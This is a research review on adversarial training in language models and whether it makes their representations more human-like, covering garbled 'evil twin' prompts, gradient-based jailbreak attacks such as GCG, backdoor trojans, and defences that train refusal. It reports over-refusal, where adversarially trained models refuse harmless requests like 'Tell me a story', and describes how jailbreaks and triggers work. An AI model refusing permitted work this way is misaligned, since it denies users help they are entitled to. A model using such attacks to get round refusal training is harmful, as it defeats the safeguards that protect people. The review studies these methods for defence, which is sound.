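As of October 2026, no published study appears to have repeated the inversion test on another robust text encoder. Recent inversion research mostly treats recoverable text as a privacy risk. *Denoising-Aware Inversion* (2026), for example, trains a network to recover text from embeddings protected by added noise. It does not test whether adversarial training makes the recovered text more meaningful.

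*On the Brittleness of CLIP Text Encoders* (Tran and Rossetto, 2025) is the closest follow-up, and tests LEAF's ViT-H/14 encoder in a search engine. Tran and Rossetto ran 190 queries on a collection of about a million video frames, altered each query in ways meant to preserve its general meaning, and measured how much the ranking of frames changed. Across all the alterations, LEAF's encoder was significantly more stable than most of the other encoders tested, and it was among the most stable after typos and punctuation changes. EVA02-L14, which uses a language model as its text encoder, was similarly stable.

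Paraphrasing a query, replacing words with synonyms, or cutting it down to keywords still changed the rankings a great deal for all the models, although EVA02-L14 tolerated paraphrases somewhat better than the others. Tran and Rossetto did not ask participants whether the reworded queries meant the same as the originals. If the meaning was unchanged, LEAF's encoder has learned to overlook spelling errors as people do, but not to recognise the same meaning in different words. This is roughly what one would expect, because the only altered sentences in its training were misspelled ones.

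## Training a language model so that its gradients name the input

Like text encoders, language models that generate text can treat gibberish much like ordinary sentences, continuing some unreadable prompts almost as they would natural ones. To address this, Gabrielli and colleagues proposed Inverse Language Modeling, which trains a model so that the gradient at each input token identifies that token. They based it on the finding that image classifiers trained to have readable gradients become more robust.

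### Evil twins

In *Prompts have evil twins*, Melamed and colleagues call these unreadable substitutes for natural prompts evil twins. They compare a natural prompt *p*\* with a candidate *p* using the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p^*\,\Vert\,p)=\mathbb{E}_{d\sim P(\cdot\mid p^*)}\big[\log P(d\mid p^*)-\log P(d\mid p)\big]$$

Here *d* is an answer that the model might give to *p*\*. The divergence is zero if each answer has the same probability after both prompts. For each natural prompt, Melamed and colleagues sampled 100 answers from Vicuna-7B, an open chat model, and used token gradients to search for a prompt that made those answers as probable as possible.

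For "Describe the star formation process.", the search found a garbled string ending in "of stars efect", with a divergence of 4.4. GPT-4 also tried to guess the prompt from the 100 answers. Its guess, "What leads to the creation of new stars?", had a divergence of 16.3. With natural logarithms, this makes a typical answer about 80 times less probable after the twin than after the original, and about 12 million times less probable after GPT-4's question. (Small differences at each token multiply over a long answer.)

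Across 100 prompts, searches that started from GPT-4's guess ended closer to the original than the guess itself 92% of the time. Searches that started from arbitrary tokens did so only 54% of the time, so the best twins depend partly on a readable starting point. Penalising unlikely wording made the search do worse on about 70% of the prompts.

Many twins found on Vicuna also worked on other models. GPT-4 rated the answers on a three-point scale and gave the top rating to 75 of Gemini Pro's 100 answers, 62 of its own and 36 of Claude 3 Haiku's.

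An evil twin has to match only the model's outputs, while a model metamer has to match its activations. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2026) proves that transformer language models give different token sequences different internal representations. A twin's representation therefore never exactly matches the original's, although the two could be very close.

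### What garbled prompts still contain

Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024), in *Evil twins are not that evil*, tested which tokens mattered in such prompts. They searched for ten-token prompts that made a model produce exactly the same short continuation as a passage from Wikipedia did. Their main results come from 208 prompts for Pythia-6.9B, an open language model, and were similar for five other models.

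In 73% of the garbled prompts, at least one token could be deleted without changing the continuation. Many of the deleted tokens were digits, punctuation or fragments of code, which probably just filled out the prompt's fixed length. The last token was almost impossible to delete or replace, and it usually led naturally into the continuation. Some of the other tokens were fillers that many unrelated tokens could replace. Others were keywords with only a few possible substitutes, often related in meaning, such as "Irish" for "Ireland".

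Some replacements changed the continuation in a sensible way. When Rakotonirina and colleagues replaced "Phoenix" with "Toronto" in one garbled prompt, the continuation changed from the largest city in Arizona to the largest city in Canada. Individual words in such a prompt can therefore affect the model's output, even when the rest of the prompt is garbled.

The four researchers also marked the tokens that looked important. The tokens they picked had a median of 2 possible substitutes, compared with 15 for the rest, so people can partly see which tokens matter. But the researchers already knew the continuation when they chose, and there were no outside participants.

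Rakotonirina and colleagues found similar properties in natural prompts. On average, they could delete 61% of a prompt's tokens without changing the continuation, often leaving an ungrammatical list of words. So even with ordinary text, the model's continuation often does not depend on words that a reader would need to make sense of the sentence.

In *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*, Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can use the information in garbled text for other tasks. They searched for strings that two models could translate back into a given natural text. They then gave these strings to other models and asked them, in ordinary English, about the content. One set of texts described invented entities, so that the models could not answer from memory, and the other contained simple arithmetic problems. The table gives the average accuracy of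 five models that were not used in the search.

| Form of the text | Invented entities | Arithmetic problems |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | 98% | 88% |
| Garbled by the search | 80% | 54% |
| Shuffled words with added symbols | 54% | 27% |

The search started from the shuffled words and made the text considerably more useful to the models. However, the garbled strings keep many of the original words. One about starfish still contains "starfish" and the numbers 7, 5 and 14. When Duan and colleagues excluded the original words from the search, the strings worked much worse. Their main comparison covers only models, so it does not show how many of the questions people could have answered from the same strings.

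Duan and colleagues also fine-tuned models on 1,000 instructions with answers, after garbling the instructions but not the answers. On a collection of benchmarks, Llama-3-70B scored 74.8% after this training, 76.0% after training on natural instructions, and 62.7% when random tokens replaced the instructions. Gemma-2-9B scored 60.5% with either natural or garbled instructions and 58.2% with no instructions, so for that model much of the benefit came from the answers.

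Garbled prompts therefore often carry meaning that a model can recover, some of it in words that a reader would also pick out. But a model that responds to a garbled prompt as it does to a clear sentence is insensitive to differences that matter to people.

### Readable gradients as a training goal in images

Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, found readable gradients in image classifiers made robust by randomised smoothing, not only in adversarially trained ones. To test the converse, Ganz and colleagues added a term for readable gradients to the usual classification loss:

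$$L=L_{\text{class}}(x,y)+\lambda\sum_{c=1}^{C}\Big[1-\cos\big(\nabla_x f_c(x),\,g(x,c)\big)\Big]$$

Here *f*_c is the score for class *c*, *C* is the number of classes, and *g*(*x*, *c*) is a direction in which the picture *x* should change to look more like that class. The simplest choice for *g* points from *x* to one arbitrary training image of class *c*. A better choice uses a diffusion model, an image generator trained to remove noise from pictures. By Bayes' rule,

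$$\nabla_x\log p(c\mid x)=\nabla_x\log p(x\mid c)-\nabla_x\log p(x)$$

and the diffusion model estimates both terms on the right. At no point does the classifier train on perturbed images.

The results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks that includes one without gradients, were:

| Training | No attack | Euclidean length 0.5 | 8/255 per pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
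| Standard | 93.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Gradients towards one image per class | 79.5% | 46.6% | 13.5% |
| Gradients from a diffusion model | 78.6% | 55.4% | 24.0% |
| Adversarial, limit on Euclidean length | 86.8% | 60.8% | 19.6% |
| Adversarial, limit per pixel | 82.5% | 56.6% | 37.6% |

Increasing the weight λ made the gradients more readable, as judged by eye, and the model more robust. It is less clear whether the readability caused the robustness. Gradients that pointed to a single arbitrary image gave most of the gain against attacks of limited Euclidean length, so forcing the gradients to follow any simple, consistent pattern might help. A useful control would be to train the gradients towards a fixed noise pattern for each class.

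### A pilot with review classification

Gabrielli and colleagues first tried almost the same loss on text. They used DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, to turn Amazon reviews into vectors, and trained only a classifier on those vectors. The 12 classes combined four languages with three star ratings. The target direction for class *c* was *u*_c − *h*, where *h* is the vector of the review being classified and *u*_c is the vector of a random review from class *c*.

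This classifier was 48.1% accurate under APGD with a limit of 0.001, compared with 36.5% for one trained in the usual way. Under the strongest single-step attack, accuracy was 25.7% and 8.9% respectively. A version called "Identity", in which the gradient for every class had to point towards the input, did worse than the usual classifier in all five tests. This is unsurprising because the predicted class depends on differences between scores, and gradients that all point the same way make it harder to raise one score relative to the others.

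These attacks need continuous inputs, so they presumably perturbed DistilBERT's vectors rather than the words of the reviews. Gabrielli and colleagues also don't report accuracy without an attack, so some of the difference could come from a better classifier rather than a more robust one. Each target direction runs from one review's vector to another's, and nobody checked whether these directions meant anything to people.

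### The backward step

The image loss needs one gradient for every class. Even with only 100 classes, Ganz and colleagues used the gradients for just ten of them at each training step to save computation. A language model chooses among all the tokens in its vocabulary, often more than 100,000, which makes the full loss impractical. Gabrielli and colleagues see this as an obstacle to using the image method on text, in addition to the differences between tokens and pixels.

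Inverse Language Modeling therefore uses only the gradient of the ordinary training loss and treats it as a prediction of the input:

1. Run the model on a passage and compute its usual loss for predicting each next token.
2. Compute the gradient of this loss with respect to the embedding *e*ᵢ of each input token.
3. Rescale the gradient and pass it through the model's output layer, which normally turns the last hidden state into a probability for every token.
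4. Compute a second loss, which is low if this layer gives a high probability to the token that actually stood at position *i*.
5. Update the weights to lower both losses. This means differentiating through the gradient from step 2, a procedure called double backpropagation.

If *W* contains the output layer's weights, the predicted input token and the combined loss are

$$\hat{x}_i=\mathrm{softmax}\big(W\,\mathrm{LayerNorm}(\varphi_i)\big),\qquad L=L_{\text{forward}}+\lambda\,\mathrm{CE}(x,\hat{x})$$

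CE is the cross-entropy, the usual loss for predicting tokens, and λ was 2. In the "value" version, φᵢ is the gradient. In the "direction" version, φᵢ is *e*ᵢ minus the gradient, which is the embedding after one step that lowers the loss.

Gabrielli and colleagues combined both versions with three tasks. In Identity, the gradient at every token has to identify that token. The BERT-like task replaces some tokens with a neutral marker, and the gradient at each marker has to identify the missing token. Inv-First does this for the first token only.

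Training can satisfy the direction version of Identity just by keeping gradients small compared with the embeddings. Suppose that "good" has the embedding (1, 0), "awful" has (0, 1), and the gradient at "good" is (0.1, 0.2). The embedding minus the gradient is (0.9, −0.2), which correctly matches "good" much better than "awful", even though the gradient alone matches "awful" better. Small gradients can increase robustness without meaning anything to a person.

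### Results on children's stories

Gabrielli and colleagues trained a three-layer language model with a 2,048-token vocabulary from scratch on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. To test inversion, they hid the beginning of a passage and reconstructed it backwards from the continuation, one token at a time, keeping the most probable candidates. The table below gives the token recall of the reconstructions, the same measure used to test LEAF's text encoders.

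They tested robustness with GCG (greedy coordinate gradient), which uses token gradients to search for a garbled beginning that leads to a given continuation. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts ordinary text. A perplexity of 5 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among five equally likely tokens.

| Training | Version | Token recall | Attack success | Perplexity |
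|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | | 20.9% | 95.9% | 4.83 |
| Identity | direction | 22.5% | 82.8% | 5.08 |
| Identity | value | 0.7% | 88.1% | 5.07 |
| BERT-like | direction | 0.1% | 85.5% | 5.42 |
| BERT-like | value | 2.9% | 0.8% | 5.79 |
| Inv-First | direction | 13.3% | 89.3% | 6.82 |
| Inv-First | value | 11.3% | 85.0% | 8.41 |

Identity with directions was the only variant that recovered more tokens than standard training, by 1.6 points. It put the right token in the right place 2.5% of the time, compared with 2.4% for standard training. Gabrielli and colleagues give no error margins for these differences. For a passage about playing in the sand, both models produced beginnings about toy cars and a window. The search for this variant started each unknown token from a bigram model's guess, which uses only the neighbouring token, so some of the tokens it recovered may come from that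 guess.

Identity with values has poor recall, probably because it was trained to identify the token that is present. In the inversion test, the input contains a guess instead of the right token, so the gradient may identify the guess.

All six variants were more robust than the standard model, including those that recovered almost nothing, and better recovery was not associated with fewer successful attacks. BERT-like training with directions lowered the attack's success rate by about 10 points with a recall of only 0.1%, so the added robustness may not depend on gradients that identify the input. A side effect of training on gradients, such as a smoother loss, is at least as plausible a cause. Smaller gradients cannot be the whole explanation, because the value versions rescale the gradient and so ignore its size.

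The successful attacks on the best inversion variant were still gibberish. Gabrielli and colleagues measured naturalness with a separate language model, Llama-3.2-1B. Under that model, the beginnings produced by these attacks had an average perplexity of about 10,900, compared with about 17,300 for attacks on the standard model and about 45 for natural beginnings. On average, the garbled beginnings still made the continuation more probable than the real ones did. The inversion variant therefore fails the test of readable optimisation almost as clearly as the standard model.

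### The variant that resisted almost every attack

GCG succeeded only 0.8% of the time against the model trained with the BERT-like variant with values. Gabrielli and colleagues repeated the experiment from the start of training and got the same result. They say it needs further investigation and do not offer an explanation. They tested this variant only with GCG, which depends on the gradients that the training changed.

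The value version may mislead the attack directly. Models in this study use the same weights for the output layer and the token embeddings. Apart from the rescaling, the score for token *b* in the backward step is therefore *e*_b·∇*L*, which HotFlip uses to estimate how much a replacement would raise the loss. Training gives the missing token the highest score. By this first-order estimate, replacing the marker with the missing token would raise the loss more than any other choice, so an attack that looks for tokens that lower the loss would avoid the correct one.

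This could also explain why the other value variants did not become as resistant. Inv-First changes the gradient only at the first position. Identity gives the highest score to the token already present, which gives little guidance on which other token to try. This explanation is a conjecture, because GCG starts from random tokens without the neutral marker, and the misleading gradients may not carry over to those tokens.

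The few attacks that succeeded on this variant lowered the loss on the continuation by an average of 3.01, the most for any model in the study, compared with 2.31 for standard training. This suggests that the variant had not simply become hard to fool. But its output distributions after the natural and the garbled beginning diverged by an average of 54.2, compared with 2.2 to 2.5 for the other variants, and Gabrielli and colleagues treat a large divergence as a sign that a model can tell the two inputs apart. Neither average is reliable because so few attacks succeeded.

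An attack that does not use gradients would help to show whether the training removed the weakness or only hid it from GCG. It could try random replacements and keep those that lower the loss, which takes little compute with a small model and 2,048 tokens. Another check would take garbled beginnings that work on the standard model and try them on this one. If either approach succeeded often, the training would only have hidden the weakness.

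### The converse claim and recovery without gradient training

Inverse Language Modeling trains for gradients that identify the input and then measures robustness, so even a perfect result would not show whether adversarial training gives a language model meaningful gradients. The inversion test on LEAF's text encoders is closer to the original claim, because their training did not reward recovering the text. The corresponding experiment for a language model would run the same inversion test on a standard version and an adversarially trained one, without training the gradients of either, and have people judge the recovered text.

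A low recall in this test also does not mean that the model has lost the information in its prompt. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (Nazir, Finlayson et al., 2025) trained a separate network to reconstruct hidden prompts from a language model's next-token probabilities. The network exactly recovered 51% of the prompts given to Llama 2 Chat. Its task was easier in one respect, because those probabilities contain much more information than the text of a continuation, which could follow many different beginnings. The result still shows that an ordinary model's outputs can identify its prompt without training on gradients.

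Gabrielli, Sestito and Masi (2026) presented the method in *Inverse Language Modeling for Robust and Grounded LLMs* at an AAAI 2026 workshop. Their revised abstract describes the recovery as "approximate inversion" that may help auditors find what triggers unsafe outputs. They had earlier named Llama models with one billion and seven billion parameters as a next step, but as of October 2026 nobody appears to have published a test at that scale.

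## What adversarial training changes inside a language model

Gabrielli and colleagues tried Inverse Language Modeling only on a very small language model. Other researchers have adversarially trained chat models with seven or eight billion parameters to prevent jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to answer a harmful request it would normally refuse. Most of their papers report how often jailbreaks still succeed. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (Abbas, Petrova and colleagues, 2025) instead uses activations to examine how the training changed a model's representation of the requests it refuses.

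### Training on perturbed embeddings

Training a chat model on discrete attacks is slow. R2D2 (Mazeika and colleagues, 2024) uses GCG to find garbled text that makes the model comply with a harmful request, then trains the model to refuse anyway. Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues calculate in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (2024) that finding one such text takes 2,570 passes through the model. Their own method, CAT (continuous adversarial training), perturbs the embeddings of the request and needs 20 passes.

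Let *x* be a harmful request, *ŷ* a harmful answer and *y* a refusal. CAT first searches for the perturbation that makes the harmful answer most probable:

$$\delta^*=\arg\max_{\lVert\delta_i\rVert_2\le\varepsilon}\;\log p_\theta\big(\hat y\mid e(x)+\delta\big)$$

Here *e*(*x*) is the sequence of token embeddings and δᵢ is the change to token *i*. The limit ε applies to each token separately and is 5% to 10% of the average length of an embedding, depending on the model. The search takes ten steps. Training then solves

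$$\min_\theta\;-\mathbb{E}\big[\log p_\theta(y\mid e(x)+\delta^*)-\log p_\theta(\hat y\mid e(x)+\delta^*)\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[\log p_\theta(y_u\mid x_u)\big]$$

The first expectation trains the model to make the refusal probable and the harmful answer improbable under the perturbation. The second covers ordinary conversations, where *x*ᵤ is a request and *y*ᵤ a helpful answer. Without this second term, the model could get a low loss by refusing everything.

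CAT is narrower than adversarial training for images. An image classifier trains on perturbed pictures of every class, so it has to become less sensitive to misleading pixel patterns in general. CAT perturbs only harmful requests, and pushes them only towards harmful answers. This trains the model to ignore perturbations when deciding whether to refuse, but puts little pressure on it to change how it represents anything else.

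CAT made all the chat models in the study more resistant, on average, to three attacks that change the text itself. One of these attacks, in which another language model keeps rewording the request, still often succeeded against two of the models. The perturbations were essential, since similar fine-tuning without them did not make a Gemma model more robust. In contrast, the film-review classifiers that Hou and colleagues tested gained almost nothing from training on perturbed embeddings. The difference in task may partly explain this, since a chat model only has to keep refusing, while a sentiment classifier must stay sensitive to small but important changes in wording.

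Some of the chat models learned to refuse requests because of their phrasing as well as their content. The harmful requests in the training data are mostly commands, and Xhonneux and colleagues found that the R2D2 model refused even the harmless command "Tell me a story". It answered when the same request began with "Could you please", and it also answered a harmful request worded that way. Their own models showed some of this tendency but refused far fewer harmless requests than R2D2. A person would consider the two requests for a story nearly identical and a harmful command very different from both, so in this respect adversarial training made the model's behaviour less like a person's.

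### Training on perturbed activations

Latent adversarial training perturbs the model further in. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, divide the network into the layers *h* before the perturbation and the layers *g* after it:

$$\min_\theta\sum_i\;\max_{\lVert\delta_i\rVert_p\le\varepsilon}L\big(g_\theta(h_\theta(x_i)+\delta_i),\,y_i\big)$$

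This attack is untargeted, meaning it raises the loss on a desirable text without aiming for a particular bad answer. Casper and colleagues wanted to fix failures that developers do not know about and have no example prompts for. They reasoned that inner layers represent concepts more abstractly than the input does, so perturbing those layers may trigger a failure even if nobody can find a text that would. If they are right, the method trains a model to withstand perturbations to concepts rather than spellings, which would make it a promising way to get human-aligned representations.

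For latent adversarial training, Casper and colleagues perturbed the residual stream of Llama-2-7B-chat at layer 4 of 32. They had first taught the model eight "trojans", keywords that trigger a nonsensical answer. Latent training removed the trojans better than embedding-space training on one dataset and worse on another. Under some settings, both methods made the trojans harder to remove. They report that the results depend on which layer is perturbed. They did not test jailbreaks.

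Perturbation size is harder to interpret for activations than for images. Every pixel uses the same scale, but one activation may normally vary a hundred times as much as another, so a perturbation of a given length can be trivial in one direction and drastic in another. Casper and colleagues also tried measuring length relative to each activation's usual variation, which made no clear difference to the results. Neither measure indicates whether a person would consider the meaning unchanged, because a perturbed activation may not correspond to any readable text.

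In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) made the attack targeted, so that the perturbation pushes the model towards a specific harmful answer, as in CAT. They perturbed only the request's tokens, in layers 8, 16, 24 and 30 at once, and limited the perturbation's Euclidean length separately in each layer. They combined this with embedding-space training. In Llama-3-8B, GCG succeeded 19.7% of the time against the original model, 3.9% after ordinary refusal training, and 0.9% after the combined adversarial training. Accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, was 63.9% after the refusal training and 61.3% after the combined training.

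### Later tests of the same methods

Newer results are less favourable to some of these methods. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Birrell and colleagues, 2026) tested CAT, its variant CAPO, and MixAT on open models from 2023 and 2024. CAPO trains without ordinary conversations because it compares the model's answers with those of the original model. MixAT, which Dékány and colleagues introduced in 2025, trains on perturbed embeddings and discrete attacks together.

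With CAPO, 44.1% of attacks still succeeded on Mistral-7B and 22.6% on Zephyr-7B, but almost none did on Llama-2-7B. With CAT, between 6% and 11% succeeded on the four models when Zhang and colleagues trained it themselves. MixAT did best on Zephyr-7B, where 1.25% of attacks succeeded, compared with 85.6% on the undefended model. Training on discrete attacks therefore seems to add protection that training on perturbed embeddings alone does not provide. The tests used only 40 harmful requests, so one request changes the success rate for one type of attack by 2.5 percentage points.

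Zhang and colleagues' addition gives more weight to the training examples with the highest loss. It usually reduced the number of successful attacks further, but one version of Llama-3-8B trained this way stopped every attack and answered only 65% of a set of simple harmless requests. As with R2D2, a model can resist attacks by refusing requests that a person would see no reason to refuse.

*Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (Fu and Wang, 2026) offers the first theory of why perturbing embeddings during training protects against attacks on text. It studies a simplified linear transformer that predicts numbers from examples in its prompt, and proves an upper limit on the model's error under attack. This limit falls as the training perturbations get larger. The theory does not predict what the model's features will look like.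 *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) makes latent training more efficient for language models used as classifiers, but does not test it on open-ended answers.

### The difference between harmful and harmless requests

Abbas and colleagues compared three versions of Llama-2-7B-chat: the original, one trained on perturbed embeddings, and one trained with Casper and colleagues' untargeted latent method at layer 4. They paired 100 harmful instructions with 100 harmless ones, such as "Give three tips for staying healthy". For each pair, they subtracted the harmless instruction's last-token activations from the harmful instruction's. They worked mainly with layer 14, where earlier work had found a direction linked to refusal.

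The result is 100 lists of 4,096 numbers, *d*₁ to *d*₁₀₀. Singular value decomposition (SVD) finds the directions in which these differences are largest. The first component is the direction *v* of length 1 that captures as much of their total squared length as possible:

$$v_1=\arg\max_{\lVert v\rVert_2=1}\sum_{i=1}^{100}(d_i\cdot v)^2$$

Each later component does the same among the directions at right angles to all earlier ones. Each component's share is the sum it captures divided by the total for all components.

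In an invented example with two pairs and activations of two numbers each, the differences are (3, 1) and (3, −1). Each has a squared length of 10, for a total of 20. The first component is the horizontal direction, which captures 9 + 9 = 18 of that total, or 90%. The vertical direction captures the other 2, or 10%.

For the three versions of the model, the shares were:

| Version of Llama-2-7B-chat | First component | Second component | Both |
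|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 49.4% | 4.8% | 54.2% |
| Trained on perturbed embeddings | 43.8% | 4.8% | 48.6% |
| Trained on perturbed activations | 54% | 20% | 74% |

Latent training concentrated refusal in fewer directions, an effect that embedding-space training did not have. Abbas and colleagues had expected latent training to spread refusal over more directions. They interpret the concentration as a more precise and comprehensive representation of refusal, which is why they say in their title that latent training "improves" it.

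### Does concentration mean improvement?

Most of the change is in the second component, whose share quadrupled while the first's rose by only about five points. The second component is about a tenth as large as the first in the original model and more than a third as large after latent training. Abbas and colleagues conclude that a single vector now approximates refusal better, but the figures fit a shift from one main direction to two at least as well. They did not determine what the second direction represents.

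The shares also don't measure how far apart harmful and harmless requests are. If both differences in the invented example shrank to a tenth of their size, the shares would still be 90% and 10%, but the two kinds of request would be much harder to tell apart. This matters because when Abbas and colleagues plotted the activations in two dimensions for layers 1, 2, 8 and 20, harmful and harmless instructions looked less separable after latent training. They judged this by eye, and two dimensions can hide a separation that exists in the other 4,094. Still, if latent training made the model distinguish harmful requests more clearly, we would expect the two kinds of instruction to look more separable.

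The paper also does not state whether Abbas and colleagues subtracted the average from their data before applying SVD, as researchers often do. Without this step, the first component mostly reflects what the pairs have in common, which could be refusal. Subtracting the average removes that shared part, so the components describe only how the pairs differ from one another. In the invented example, the average difference is (3, 0), and subtracting it leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), so the vertical direction would have a share of 100%.

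The result is harder to interpret because the harmful and harmless instructions also differ in topic and vocabulary. The harmful ones come from AdvBench, a collection of requests that a model should refuse, and the harmless ones from Alpaca, a collection of everyday tasks. Part of each difference may therefore have nothing to do with refusal. Pairs of instructions that have nearly the same wording, but only one of which is harmful, would isolate refusal better.

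Abbas and colleagues studied one model and reported no error margins for the shares, so a second training run might give different shares. They also did not train a version on random perturbations of the activations, a control that Casper and colleagues had used. Training with random noise might produce the same second component.

The concentrated representation was also the easiest of the three to disable, although its difference from the original model could be due to chance.

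Even if all these doubts were resolved, concentration would not measure human alignment. If a model put all commands at one end of a single direction and all polite questions at the other, the differences between them would be perfectly concentrated. But the model would have separated requests by grammar, which people would consider irrelevant to whether a request is harmful. To show an improvement in the sense used for image classifiers, researchers would have to compare the model's distinctions with people's.

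### More than one kind of refusal

People refuse requests for many reasons besides thinking them wrong. A doctor might decline to diagnose a stranger online, and someone might decline to answer a question that makes no sense. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models represent such cases differently. They sorted requests into 11 categories, including hate speech, help with crime, professional advice, requests beyond the model's abilities, and incomplete questions. They used three chat models and added no adversarial training, though the models' developers may have used some.

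For each category, Joad and colleagues computed a direction by averaging a model's activations over 32 requests that the model should not simply answer and subtracting the average for 32 harmless ones. If refusal had a single direction, the cosine similarity between any two of these directions would be close to 1. In Gemma-2-9B, it was typically 0.4 to 0.6, an angle of about 53 to 66 degrees, and several pairs were nearly at right angles.

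The directions fell into intelligible groups. Those for unsafe or inappropriate content were closer to one another than to those for impossible or unclear requests. Joad and colleagues then used sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite an activation as a sum of a few features from a large set. They found a core of features common to many categories and a larger number specific to one or a few, such as those for legal disclaimers. The common core helps explain why earlier researchers found a single direction.

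These results make a concentrated representation look less desirable. If latent training squeezed all 11 categories into two directions, the model would lose distinctions that people make, even though those directions would explain a larger share of the variance. AdvBench contains only harmful requests, so the experiment by Abbas and colleagues could not detect such a loss. The second component they found could equally be a gain, because latent training might have made recognising harm more distinct from carrying out a refusal. Joad and colleagues cite work by Zhang and Sun that separates these two steps. Repeating the 11-category analysis on the three versions of Llama-2-7B-chat would help distinguish these possibilities.

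### Comparing distances with human judgements

A direct test of human alignment would use representational similarity analysis (RSA), which compares the distances between items in a model with the differences that people perceive:

1. Choose a set of items and collect people's judgements of how different the items in each pair are.
2. Run the model on each item and record its activations at one layer.
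3. Compute the distance between each pair of activations, usually as one minus their cosine similarity.
4. Rank the pairs by human judgement and by model distance, and calculate the correlation between the two rankings.

Suppose people find red and orange most alike, red and blue less alike, and orange and blue least alike. If a model's distances are 0.3 for red and orange, 0.2 for red and blue, and 0.6 for orange and blue, the first two pairs are in reverse order. The rank correlation between the model's order and the human order is 0.5; it would be 1 if the two orders matched.

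In *Geometry of Human Perceptual Domains Emerges Transiently in LLM Representations*, Singh and Chopra (2026) used RSA to compare ordinary language models' representations of colour, emotion, pitch and taste with human perception. Their prompts contained items such as the computer code for a colour or the frequency of a tone. In the middle layers, colours formed a circle much like the human colour wheel, and tones lay along a smooth arc in order of pitch. This structure was weak in the first layers and usually faded in the last ones, though it lasted longer for emotions. For taste, the overall map resembled the human one, but the RSA scores were lower and varied erratically from layer to layer.

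Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idrobo (2026), in *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models*, are more sceptical about colour. They gave six models colour names that people had written in several languages, and compared distances between the models' representations with distances in CIE–LAB, a colour space designed so that equal distances look about equally large to people. Agreement ranged from 0 to 0.2, where 1 is a perfect match, and it too peaked before the last layers and then collapsed. The models' arrangement of colours was more similar between languages than it was to human colour perception, with between-language scores of 0.15 to 0.7.

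The two papers do not flatly contradict each other, because their methods differ. Singh and Chopra used exact colour codes and highlight each model's best layer, while Loyola and colleagues' data include some names, such as "garden's darkest night", that would leave a person guessing too. The papers also measured agreement differently. But the contrast shows how much a score can depend on the items and the layer, so a comparison of robust and standard models would have to keep both the same. Choosing the best layer separately for each model could produce a difference by chance, unless researchers chose it on one set of items and tested it on another.

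Neither paper includes an adversarially trained model. None of the adversarial training studies described above compares its models with human similarity judgements or brain recordings, so they don't show whether such training makes a language model's representations more human-aligned. Brain recordings alone might not be enough to answer this, because in Feather and colleagues' speech networks, how well a network predicted brain activity was largely unrelated to whether people could recognise its metamers.

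The comparison would need at least four versions of one model, all fine-tuned on the same data: one with no perturbations, one with random perturbations, one with adversarial perturbations to its embeddings, and one with adversarial perturbations to its activations. For refusal, people could judge which of two requests is more like a third, as in the two-alternative forced choices for images. Given "Tell me a story", they would presumably choose "Could you please tell me a story?" over a harmful command. If the harmful command were closer in a model's representations, the model would be grouping requests by their grammar.

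Tests on colour or pitch would show whether the effect extends beyond refusal. CAT and targeted latent training might not affect the results, because they perturb only harmful requests. Casper and colleagues' untargeted method is a better candidate because it can perturb the activations for any text, including descriptions of colours and sounds.

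## Whether robust reward models agree better with people

Reward models are easier than chat models to compare with people, because developers train them on people's choices between responses and can test them on choices left out of training. Developers then use the reward models' scores to train chat models, a procedure called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

### Turning choices into scores

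The training data consist of prompts with two responses each and a record of which response people preferred. Developers replace a language model's output layer with one that produces a single number *r*(*x*, *y*), the score of response *y* to prompt *x*. The Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952, turns two scores into the probability that people prefer the first response:

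$$P(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}}=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big)$$

If people preferred response *y*_w to response *y*_l, the training loss for that pair is −log σ(*r*(*x*, *y*_w) − *r*(*x*, *y*_l)), where σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + *e*⁻ᶻ).

Suppose a reward model gives a good response a score of 1.2 and a faulty one 2.0. The difference is −0.8, so the model gives the good response only a 31% chance of being preferred. If developers add this pair to the training data with the good response marked as preferred, the loss is −log 0.31, or 1.17. Its gradient pushes the good response's score up and the faulty one's down, each with a strength of 1 − 0.31 = 0.69. If one step moved the scores by exactly that much, they would become 1.89 and 1.31, the good response's chance would rise to 64%, and the next push would have a strength of only 0.36. A pair that the model already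 ranks correctly with 95% confidence gives a push of 0.05, so the pairs it gets wrong have the most influence.

Training a reward model to give a faulty response a lower score changes the network's weights, so it also changes the scores of other responses. If the faulty response has no punctuation, the update may lower the scores of all unpunctuated text. If it is merely longer than the good response, the update may lower the scores of long responses, including good ones.

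### Why the trained model acts as an adversary

The language model that developers train with these scores is called the policy. Training adjusts the policy π to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\Vert\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

The second term penalises the policy for drifting from its starting point π_ref, and β sets the size of the penalty. A simpler method, best-of-*n* sampling, samples *n* responses from the policy and keeps the one with the highest score.

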